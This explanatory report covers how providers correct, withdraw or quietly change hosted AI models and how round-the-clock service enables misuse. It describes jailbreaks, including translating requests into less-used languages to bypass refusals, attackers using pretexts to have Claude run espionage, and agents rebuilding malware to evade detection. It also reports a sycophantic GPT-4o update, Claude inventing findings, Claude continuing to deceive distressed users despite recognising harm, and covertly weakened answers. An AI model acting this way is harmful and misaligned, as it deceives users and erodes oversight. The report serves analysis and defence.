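The quickest thing to change is the system prompt, the written instructions that the provider adds to each conversation before the user's first message. Editing it requires no training, but the model may not follow the new instructions reliably. A new classifier takes longer because the provider has to train and test it. To change the weights, the developer trains the model further, tests the result and loads the new weights onto its machines. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

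The provider can also lower usage limits, take away tools such as web browsing, or stop offering the model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) organised these options into a plan for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a model more capable. Their plan applies only to hosted models.

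| Correction | What the provider does | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Bans some users, or keeps access only for an approved list | Mythos 5 returned first to approved US organisations in June 2026 |
| Limit frequency | Caps requests, users or applications | Anthropic capped Fable 5 at half of many subscribers' weekly limits in July 2026 |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters answers, disables fine-tuning or shortens the text the model can consider | Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026 |
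| Restrict uses | Prohibits some applications or blocks tools | OpenAI prohibits customers from training substitute models on its answers |
| Shut down | Withdraws the model, cuts its power or deletes it | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 |

A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly request limit, and users build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters. The company then withdraws its model from approved customers too, because the attackers could break into their accounts.

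O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of correcting a model in use into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The provider should decide beforehand what would trigger each correction and who has the authority to order it. It should also arrange substitutes that customers can use during an interruption, and state in their contracts that it may interrupt the service. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread quickly, while people are better at judging ambiguous ones.

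Many of these tools existed before 2023, and O'Brien and colleagues expected company staff to know them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the proposal as one layer of a broader defence. Preparation has improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak, and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. But Anthropic and its partners were still drafting their scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, almost three years after O'Brien and colleagues called for a common approach to corrections.

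### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
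| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring it, after about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

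A simplified score shows how that can happen:

R = m + k·u

Suppose an answer's total score is *m* + *ku*, where *m* is the main signal, *u* is user approval and *k* is the weight given to approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total when *k* is 0.2 (0.86 to 0.78), but the flattering one does when *k* is 0.5 (1.05 to 0.95). As this invented example shows, a useful signal can do harm when it gets too much weight.

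The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users also tried the model and liked it, but people often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured what they liked was poorly suited to catching this fault. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

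Over the weekend, OpenAI recognised the fault from user feedback and its own monitoring. The new system prompt reduced the harm within hours, but the full reversal took another day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The reversal was complete about five days after the first release, which is quick for replacing a model used by hundreds of millions of people but slow if the fault is dangerous. It couldn't undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed.

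OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the figures look good. It also said it would invite some users to try models early. The company hadn't announced the April update to ChatGPT because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would announce even subtle updates from then on.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o to keep the older model. They valued its tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency, according to VentureBeat. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it did so only for paying subscribers.

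On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

If half of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users opened it on a given day, the 0.1 per cent who chose GPT-4o would still number 450,000. If OpenAI counted free users, who could not choose the model, the percentage also understates its popularity among those who could. Among 50 million subscribers, 450,000 would be almost 1 per cent.

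PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for protests at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. On 10 February, the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking promises about GPT-4o's future and failing to give "plenty of notice" (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI withdrew the model on the planned date.

Users' attachment to a model gives a provider reasons both to keep it and to retire it. Someone who relies on the model for comfort may suffer when it disappears, but a model known for pleasing people may also give bad advice to someone in distress. Longer notice of GPT-4o's retirement would have helped users prepare for the loss without requiring OpenAI to keep the model indefinitely. Users could not count on the replacements lasting either, since OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, six weeks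 after citing it as a reason to retire GPT-4o.

Developers had more time than people who used the app. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models remain available through the API, so a person who could write or install a suitable program could still talk to GPT-4o. But many users who were attached to the model probably knew only the app.

### Fable 5's removal and return

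In both GPT-4o cases, OpenAI decided what to change and when. With Fable 5, the US government forced the decision.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials about Fable 5 |
| Friday 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
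| Friday 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifted the restrictions |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time without details of the security concern. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, Americans lost the models too. Its other models stayed available. The order lasted 18 days. Most customers had access to Fable 5 for only three days before losing it for about 19.

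The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico reported several calls in which Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow. The company therefore seems to have known about the complaint, even if nobody had told it an order was coming.

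The evidence came from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said their method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could do the same work. If those tests were sound, the Amazon finding was a poor reason to withdraw the model.

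Officials may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same method, but couldn't establish why. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. The UK's AISI had also found a more worrying weakness. AISI's Xander Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), said his team obtained malicious answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days of work, could sometimes get the model to use tools to carry out several steps of an attack. It isn't clear whether AISI's findings influenced the order.

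These findings gave the government some reason to question the safeguards, but excluding foreigners was an odd remedy because an American could use the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic was able to return Fable 5 to service after adding the classifier that blocked Amazon's method. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. That assessment makes it harder to argue that flaws in the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model worldwide.

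Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence. The dispute was therefore over how the government used its power and whether the evidence was good enough.

### The cost of switching off

O'Brien and colleagues warned that companies would find it harder to withdraw models as more people came to depend on them. They compared two early withdrawals, both made before many customers had built anything on the models. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts.

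A provider that withdraws a model loses revenue, while much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the provider. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and has a suspected flaw with a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. Withdrawing the model for two days to repair it would cost the provider $40 million and prevent an expected $50 million in harm. But if lawsuits would make the provider pay for only a fifth of the harm, withdrawal would save it only an expected $10 million, so it has a financial reason to leave the model on.

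If customers also lost $30 million while the model was unavailable, the total cost of withdrawal would rise to $70 million, more than the expected harm. If a substitute cut the customers' losses to $5 million, the total would fall to $45 million and withdrawal would be worthwhile again. The figures are invented, but they show why preparing substitutes makes it easier for a provider to act on an uncertain warning.

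Competition makes withdrawing a model even harder. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because it was short of computing power, but reversed that plan in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company is reluctant to remove a model from its subscriptions to save computing power, it will also be reluctant to withdraw one over a possible danger while rivals keep selling theirs.

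The June withdrawal alarmed politicians abroad. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Their concern about dependence is reasonable, but three days was too short for many hospitals to come to rely on Fable 5 itself, and older Claude models were still running, so an outage of a whole service is a better test of dependence.

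### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to company information reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Duration, Pacific Time | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 am, with another period of errors later | Routing error |
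| Claude's website, API and programming tools | During the morning, until 9:16 am | Infrastructure problem |
| Grok's apps and API | About three and a half hours for some services | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. The complaints show that many people noticed the outage within minutes, but not how many lost access or how seriously they were affected. Most users don't report an outage, and some who do may have lost only a trivial conversation. Claude's API and programming tools failed along with its website, so software built on the model was also at risk.

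SpaceXAI apologised to companies that use its computing power, but no public evidence shows that the three outages had a common cause. Whether outages share a cause matters to anyone who keeps a second provider in reserve. Two providers might each be unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year. Both would be down at once for 53 minutes a year if their failures were independent, but for about 44 hours if half of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause.

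Shared suppliers can cause such failures. OpenAI (2025) traced an outage on 18 November 2025 to a faulty configuration at an outside networking company. Some users couldn't open ChatGPT's website for about three hours, although the mobile apps and API kept working. Customers' apps can also make an outage worse by repeating failed requests. If every app retries a failed login three times, the login system gets four times as many requests when it is least able to handle them. After one overload, OpenAI said it would improve how its systems handle retries so that temporary failures don't spread.

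Outages are also fairly frequent. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI had its fourth service incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A business that can't work through a few hours' outage would have much more trouble with a 19-day withdrawal.

### Changes nobody announces

A change that makes a model worse can be harder for users to notice than the model's withdrawal. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. Requests about cybersecurity and biology were instead visibly passed to another model.

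Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At a billion requests a day, that would be 300,000 weakened answers a day. Despite the disclosure, a user couldn't tell whether a particular bad answer was one of them.

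Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

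Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduces, was that visible safeguards take time to build because they must be robust to people probing them. That is a real advantage of secrecy. But an honest user who is refused knows to look for help elsewhere, whereas a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a good idea or publish a false result.

Small changes are also hard to prove from outside. To compare the accuracy of two versions, a researcher needs roughly this many test questions for each:

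n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of questions that each version answers correctly. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It takes about 290 questions per version to detect a drop from 80 to 70 per cent, and about 2,900 to detect a drop from 80 to 77 per cent. The researcher must also have tested the old version before it became unavailable. A general test would almost certainly miss a restriction that affects 0.03 per cent of requests.

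Earlier in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes had made Claude Code worse. Without a record of what changed, users can't easily tell whether the tool has deteriorated or they have given it harder work. Similarly, scientists who can't reproduce a published result may not know whether the original was wrong or the model has changed.

### Fixed versions and notice periods

Version pinning lets a customer choose a particular version of a model and keep it until the provider retires it. API customers name the model they want in each request, for example "claude-fable-5-2" for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Pinning works only if the provider promises not to change what the name refers to. In ChatGPT, the name GPT-4o referred to several different sets of weights.

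Even if the weights stay fixed, the service around them can change. Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic added the new cybersecurity classifier in June and relaxed the biology classifier in August. A programmer who ran the same task before and after the June change could therefore get an answer from Fable 5 the first time and from Opus 4.8 the second. To make results reproducible, a provider would also have to state with each answer which versions of its classifiers and system prompt it used, which it could do without revealing how they work.

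Pinning also has drawbacks. The provider must keep the old weights in the memory of working machines, even if few people use them. Ten old models the size of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy at least 80 H100 chips. A pinned model also keeps any faults in its weights. The provider can block some dangerous answers with a new classifier, but a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy affects the tone of ordinary conversation and is harder to filter out.

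Notice periods give customers time to test a replacement. Google Cloud lists 8 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, almost a year after its release, whereas ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice before losing GPT-4o. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations and universities can turn on some older models for a limited time after an update. Ordinary subscribers could also benefit from such a transition, particularly those who rely on a model for emotional support or because of a disability.

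Customers cannot always rely on a notice period, because a provider that discovers a serious flaw may have to act within hours, and a government order can override the date in a contract. After Fable 5 became unavailable, the law firm Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. A customer who follows that advice has to test a substitute model in advance, because instructions written for one model may not work well on another.

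## What availability at all hours and in most countries changes

Hosted models normally answer at any hour, in most countries and in many languages, so outages stand out. Attackers can leave software agents running overnight, or send a request in a language that the safeguards handle badly. Someone who can't sleep can talk to a chatbot until morning. A capable model on a private computer would also allow some of this, so constant service is only part of the cause.

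### Attacks that run overnight

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

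The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The software recorded the results, so a campaign could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened.

| Task | Claude's time | Human operator's time |
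|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extract a database and sort the contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the longer times in the table, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks of the first kind at once, or 18 of the second. In practice the operators had more work, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

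Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The company doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. It does say that the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Smaller groups now work in a similar way. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan, who targeted about 50 organisations. Some of their agents searched security products for unknown flaws while the operators were away. Another 13 agents collected documents on a schedule. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

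Hackers have run automatic scanners overnight for decades, and a large intelligence agency can employ a night shift. A model can now interpret a scanner's results and decide what to try next, whereas older programs needed a person for this. That change comes from the model's ability, while the hosted service provides the computing power, so two students can run many agents at once without buying the machines that a comparable open-weight model needs.

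More autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step.

### Malware that agents rebuild

Anthropic links a Russian espionage operation it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If so, they changed and retested the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

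Agents available at all hours undermine defences that rely on slowing attackers down. Suppose, using invented figures, that security products take ten days to recognise a new piece of malware. If attackers then need 20 days to build a replacement, they have undetected malware a third of the time. If agents can rebuild it in two hours, they have it more than 99 per cent of the time. This calculation applies only to defences that look for known features of a file. Defenders can still watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar device joining an employee's account.

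Anthropic doesn't say how long the group kept rebuilding its malware automatically. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) covers a part of the campaign in which the group hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. It dates the group's AI-assisted operations from February 2026 and the hotel attacks from early May, and describes the intrusions as ongoing in late July. The group therefore used AI for at least about five months, but it may have automated the rebuilding for only some of that time.

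### 117 messages a minute

The fake dating network of April 2026 shows how much one operator can do with a model that is available at all hours. Claude's invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of 117 a minute, day and night. At least 25,000 people received them, so each person got at most about 94 messages on average, or fewer than seven a day, a rate no single user would have found suspicious.

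If a person could write one such message a minute, the studio would have needed about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. It recruited some people, mainly for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to tap, and the studio paid them per message.

The studio told Claude never to reveal that its characters were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. But the set-up looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but continued the deception in its reply. A monitoring system could have detected such reasoning.

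The number of copies of the model that could run at once mattered more here than the long hours. A service open only eight hours a day could have sent as many messages by sending them three times as fast. Night-time availability still mattered because it let the characters reply whenever a lonely user wrote. A much weaker chatbot could also have replied at any hour, but fewer people would have believed it was human.

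### How quickly providers respond

If someone had discovered the studio's activity at six on a Friday evening and nobody had acted until nine on Monday morning, Claude would have sent another 440,000 messages. A break-in can take much less time than that weekend gap. The published cases give some idea of how fast attackers work but very little of how fast the provider responds.

| Case | Attackers' pace | Published response time |
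|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month | None |
| Chinese espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Multiple operations per second at its peak | Ten days of investigation and bans after detection |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | From one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | None |
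| Attack on AI suppliers, 2026 | About 30 companies in about four days | None |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | A month of work on stolen API keys | None |

Ten days may be a reasonable time to find every account in a large operation, but a three-hour break-in would end before most investigations had properly started. Only an automated system is likely to interrupt it. Some already exist, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean malware campaign among its cases. In the extortion case, the company began developing a classifier for that kind of activity only after it had banned the accounts, so the classifier could help only against later attackers.

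Even with automation, people still have to make some decisions, particularly when a false alarm would stop a hospital's software or lead to a police report. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees, because each works about 40 of the week's 168 hours. A provider also needs staff who understand malware, biology and suicide risk and can work in several languages, and few people have all of these skills.

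Anthropic promised in June 2026 to have a team monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, but it doesn't say in its threat reports how many investigators work at night or how long misuse usually lasts before the first ban. Providers could publish the typical time from an automated flag to a human decision, with separate figures for nights and weekends. Yearly averages would help outsiders judge how quickly providers respond without revealing to attackers which nights are understaffed.

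### Safeguards in less-used languages

A worldwide service receives requests in languages that its developer has barely tested. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated safety systems, describes a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past one popular model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. That figure counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of several languages, so it is a fair measure of what a determined attacker could do but overstates the risk in any one language.

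More recent tests still find a gap, though its size varies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models in 23 languages and found that the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in widely used languages and 43.9 per cent in less-used ones. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that refusals fell from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in the four languages it covers.

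*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers (9.3 per cent) to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Part of the difference between the studies may come from what they count. A model that fails to refuse may still give a confused or useless answer, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean dangerous help. The test was small, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers that another model had labelled unsafe.

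Models aren't always safest in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of the English prompts and only 12.3 per cent of the Bengali ones. Very few of Grok's safe answers came from misunderstanding the prompt, so poor comprehension doesn't by itself explain the lower Bengali rate.

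Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 were most vulnerable in English. This is weak evidence of a general reversal, because many of the 61 are the same model at different randomness settings, and the 22 include all 16 Grok configurations. The finding is better evidence about how particular companies train their models than about English.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a pupil and each harmful prompt as an exam question:

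P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The term *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the language's general difficulty, and *τ* is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor *α* describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

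Suppose *α* is 1 and a model's *θ* exceeds a prompt's *β* by 3. The model then answers safely 95 per cent of the time in English. In another language, if the language and the prompt together add 1 to the difficulty and *δ* stays at zero, the model answers safely 88 per cent of the time, so unsafe answers are about two and a half times as common.

Bad translation explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in *τ*, although a few serious mistranslations produced extreme values. The prompts with unusually large gaps were often about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Native speakers also found prompts that were translated perfectly but relied on ideas that didn't carry over to the other culture.

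### Repairing the gap

*Low-Resource Safety Failures* offers a more hopeful explanation for many of the failures. The models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests in less-used languages, but the harmful ones scored lower, often below the level at which the model refuses. A provider could correct this with a probe like those Anthropic already uses against jailbreaks, setting a different threshold where necessary. Some models needed a few examples in the target language, while others improved without any.

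People often mix languages within a sentence, and a threshold chosen for Hindi may not suit a message that is half English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can also be less effective on mixed-language prompts.

Separate safety classifiers don't necessarily fill the gap. One recent open classifier covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural* notes that the multilingual training data for such systems relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. A classifier trained on these can learn to recognize English threats translated into Swahili but miss the threats that Swahili speakers actually make. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests classifiers in African languages, found scores as high as 98.56 out of 100 in English and calls such results a "deceptive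 ceiling" because they don't carry over to less-used languages.

An attacker doesn't need to speak any of these languages, since a translation program can convert both the request and the answer. If a request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer in each of 20 languages, an attacker who tried them all would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. People who speak only a neglected language get the weaker protection whenever they use the model.

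Country blocks do little about misuse in languages where a model's trained refusals are weaker, because an attacker in a supported country can write in any language. Worldwide service exposes this gap to many more people but doesn't cause it, since a private copy of the same model would have the same gap.

### Local law and local help

A fluent answer can still be wrong for the country where the user lives. Advice to call the police may protect someone whose family is threatening them for being gay, but more than 60 countries criminalize gay sex, and in those countries the same advice could get that person arrested. The answer has to fit the user's country as well as their language, and the language doesn't always identify the country, since Spanish, for example, is an official language in about 20.

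A crisis number can also be wrong for the user's country. Someone in London who gets an American number has to search again when they may not have the energy. The provider may get the person's country wrong if they use a VPN, as some people in danger have good reason to do. The safest answer may be to ask where the person is, explain why, and suggest contacting a trusted person nearby while they look for a service. In places with no working crisis line, that trusted person may be the only help available.

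Recognising harmful speech also requires local knowledge. Language models that judged text in 28 languages had trouble with subtle, context-dependent harm such as microaggressions, according to *Harm Is Behavioural*. A provider would need local reviewers to recognise much of it, and they would have to be available when people in their country use the service.

### People in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Because the service had about 800 million weekly users, even the small percentages it found represented many people.

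| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap. The numbers are also uncertain because OpenAI inferred them from conversations without diagnosing anyone. If the detection method wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless users, those errors alone would add about 800,000 people to a row's count.

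The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some turn to one because they already feel desperate. To measure the effect of the service, a researcher would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to ChatGPT's default model. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians. OpenAI also began routing sensitive exchanges to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added gentle prompts to take breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and the *GPT-5.1 System Card* includes both in the review before a model's release.

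Scores on these tests have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* compares a new voice model, released in July 2026, with ChatGPT's previous voice mode. Higher scores are better.

| Subject | Previous voice mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older voice models handled badly, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations. Still, the drop in the emotional reliance score is a concern, because a natural voice probably makes it easier to treat the model as a companion.

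### A fix that stays in one app

Anthropic had a similar setback with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It reported that some of the models' responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. The change was quick, but other companies that use Claude through the API write their own system prompts, so a person in crisis who talks to the same model through a companion app may not benefit from it.

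Testing the model without those instructions can reveal such a weakness. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests without the system prompt on three kinds of message: requests from people at clear risk, harmless questions about subjects such as suicide prevention research, and ambiguous cases such as fiction. The harmless questions matter because a model that gave everyone only a hotline number would do well on the first group but fail students, novelists and grieving relatives.

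### Lawsuits and long conversations

Several families have blamed ChatGPT for deaths. In one wrongful-death case over an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

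Even if ChatGPT did suggest getting help, it may also have done harm. A chatbot can give someone the right helpline number early in the evening and a dangerous answer after midnight. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, when parts of the model's safety training may weaken. Constant availability makes this problem worse because it lets people keep talking for hours, and those who talk longest can get the least reliable protection.

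The two causes are easier to tell apart in other cases. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 was a fault of the model, which would have given bad advice at any hour. But a friend equally inclined to agree eventually goes to bed, while a chatbot can go on confirming a delusion for as many hours as the user wants. Developers could reduce the harm in each answer by improving the model, and the number of answers by limiting use.

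Researchers cannot isolate the effect of round-the-clock availability using complaints or weekly totals. A trial could give two groups the same model and restrict one group's long sessions at night, but withholding the service from someone in crisis could be dangerous. Researchers could instead use unplanned outages to check whether calls to crisis lines rise when ChatGPT goes down overnight.

### Help at night

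For someone with no therapist and no friends awake, a chatbot may be the only source of conversation at three in the morning. It costs little or nothing, and the person can use it without admitting to anyone they know that they are struggling.

There is some evidence that this kind of help can work. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, in a trial with 210 adults and published the results in 2025. Symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average among participants with depression who used it. Dartmouth also reported that use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night.

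The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it measured the benefit over having no immediate treatment. That comparison is right for people who would otherwise have nobody, but it can't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. Dartmouth's staff also supervised the conversations, and a general chatbot with a billion users can't be supervised in the same way. Since participants could use Therabot whenever they liked, the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from night-time access.

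A fixed closing time is hard to justify when the service may be helping people. A break reminder is milder, but it suits someone who has lost track of time better than someone who is afraid to be alone, who could feel rejected by it. For that person, a safer reminder would offer help contacting somebody and then let them continue.

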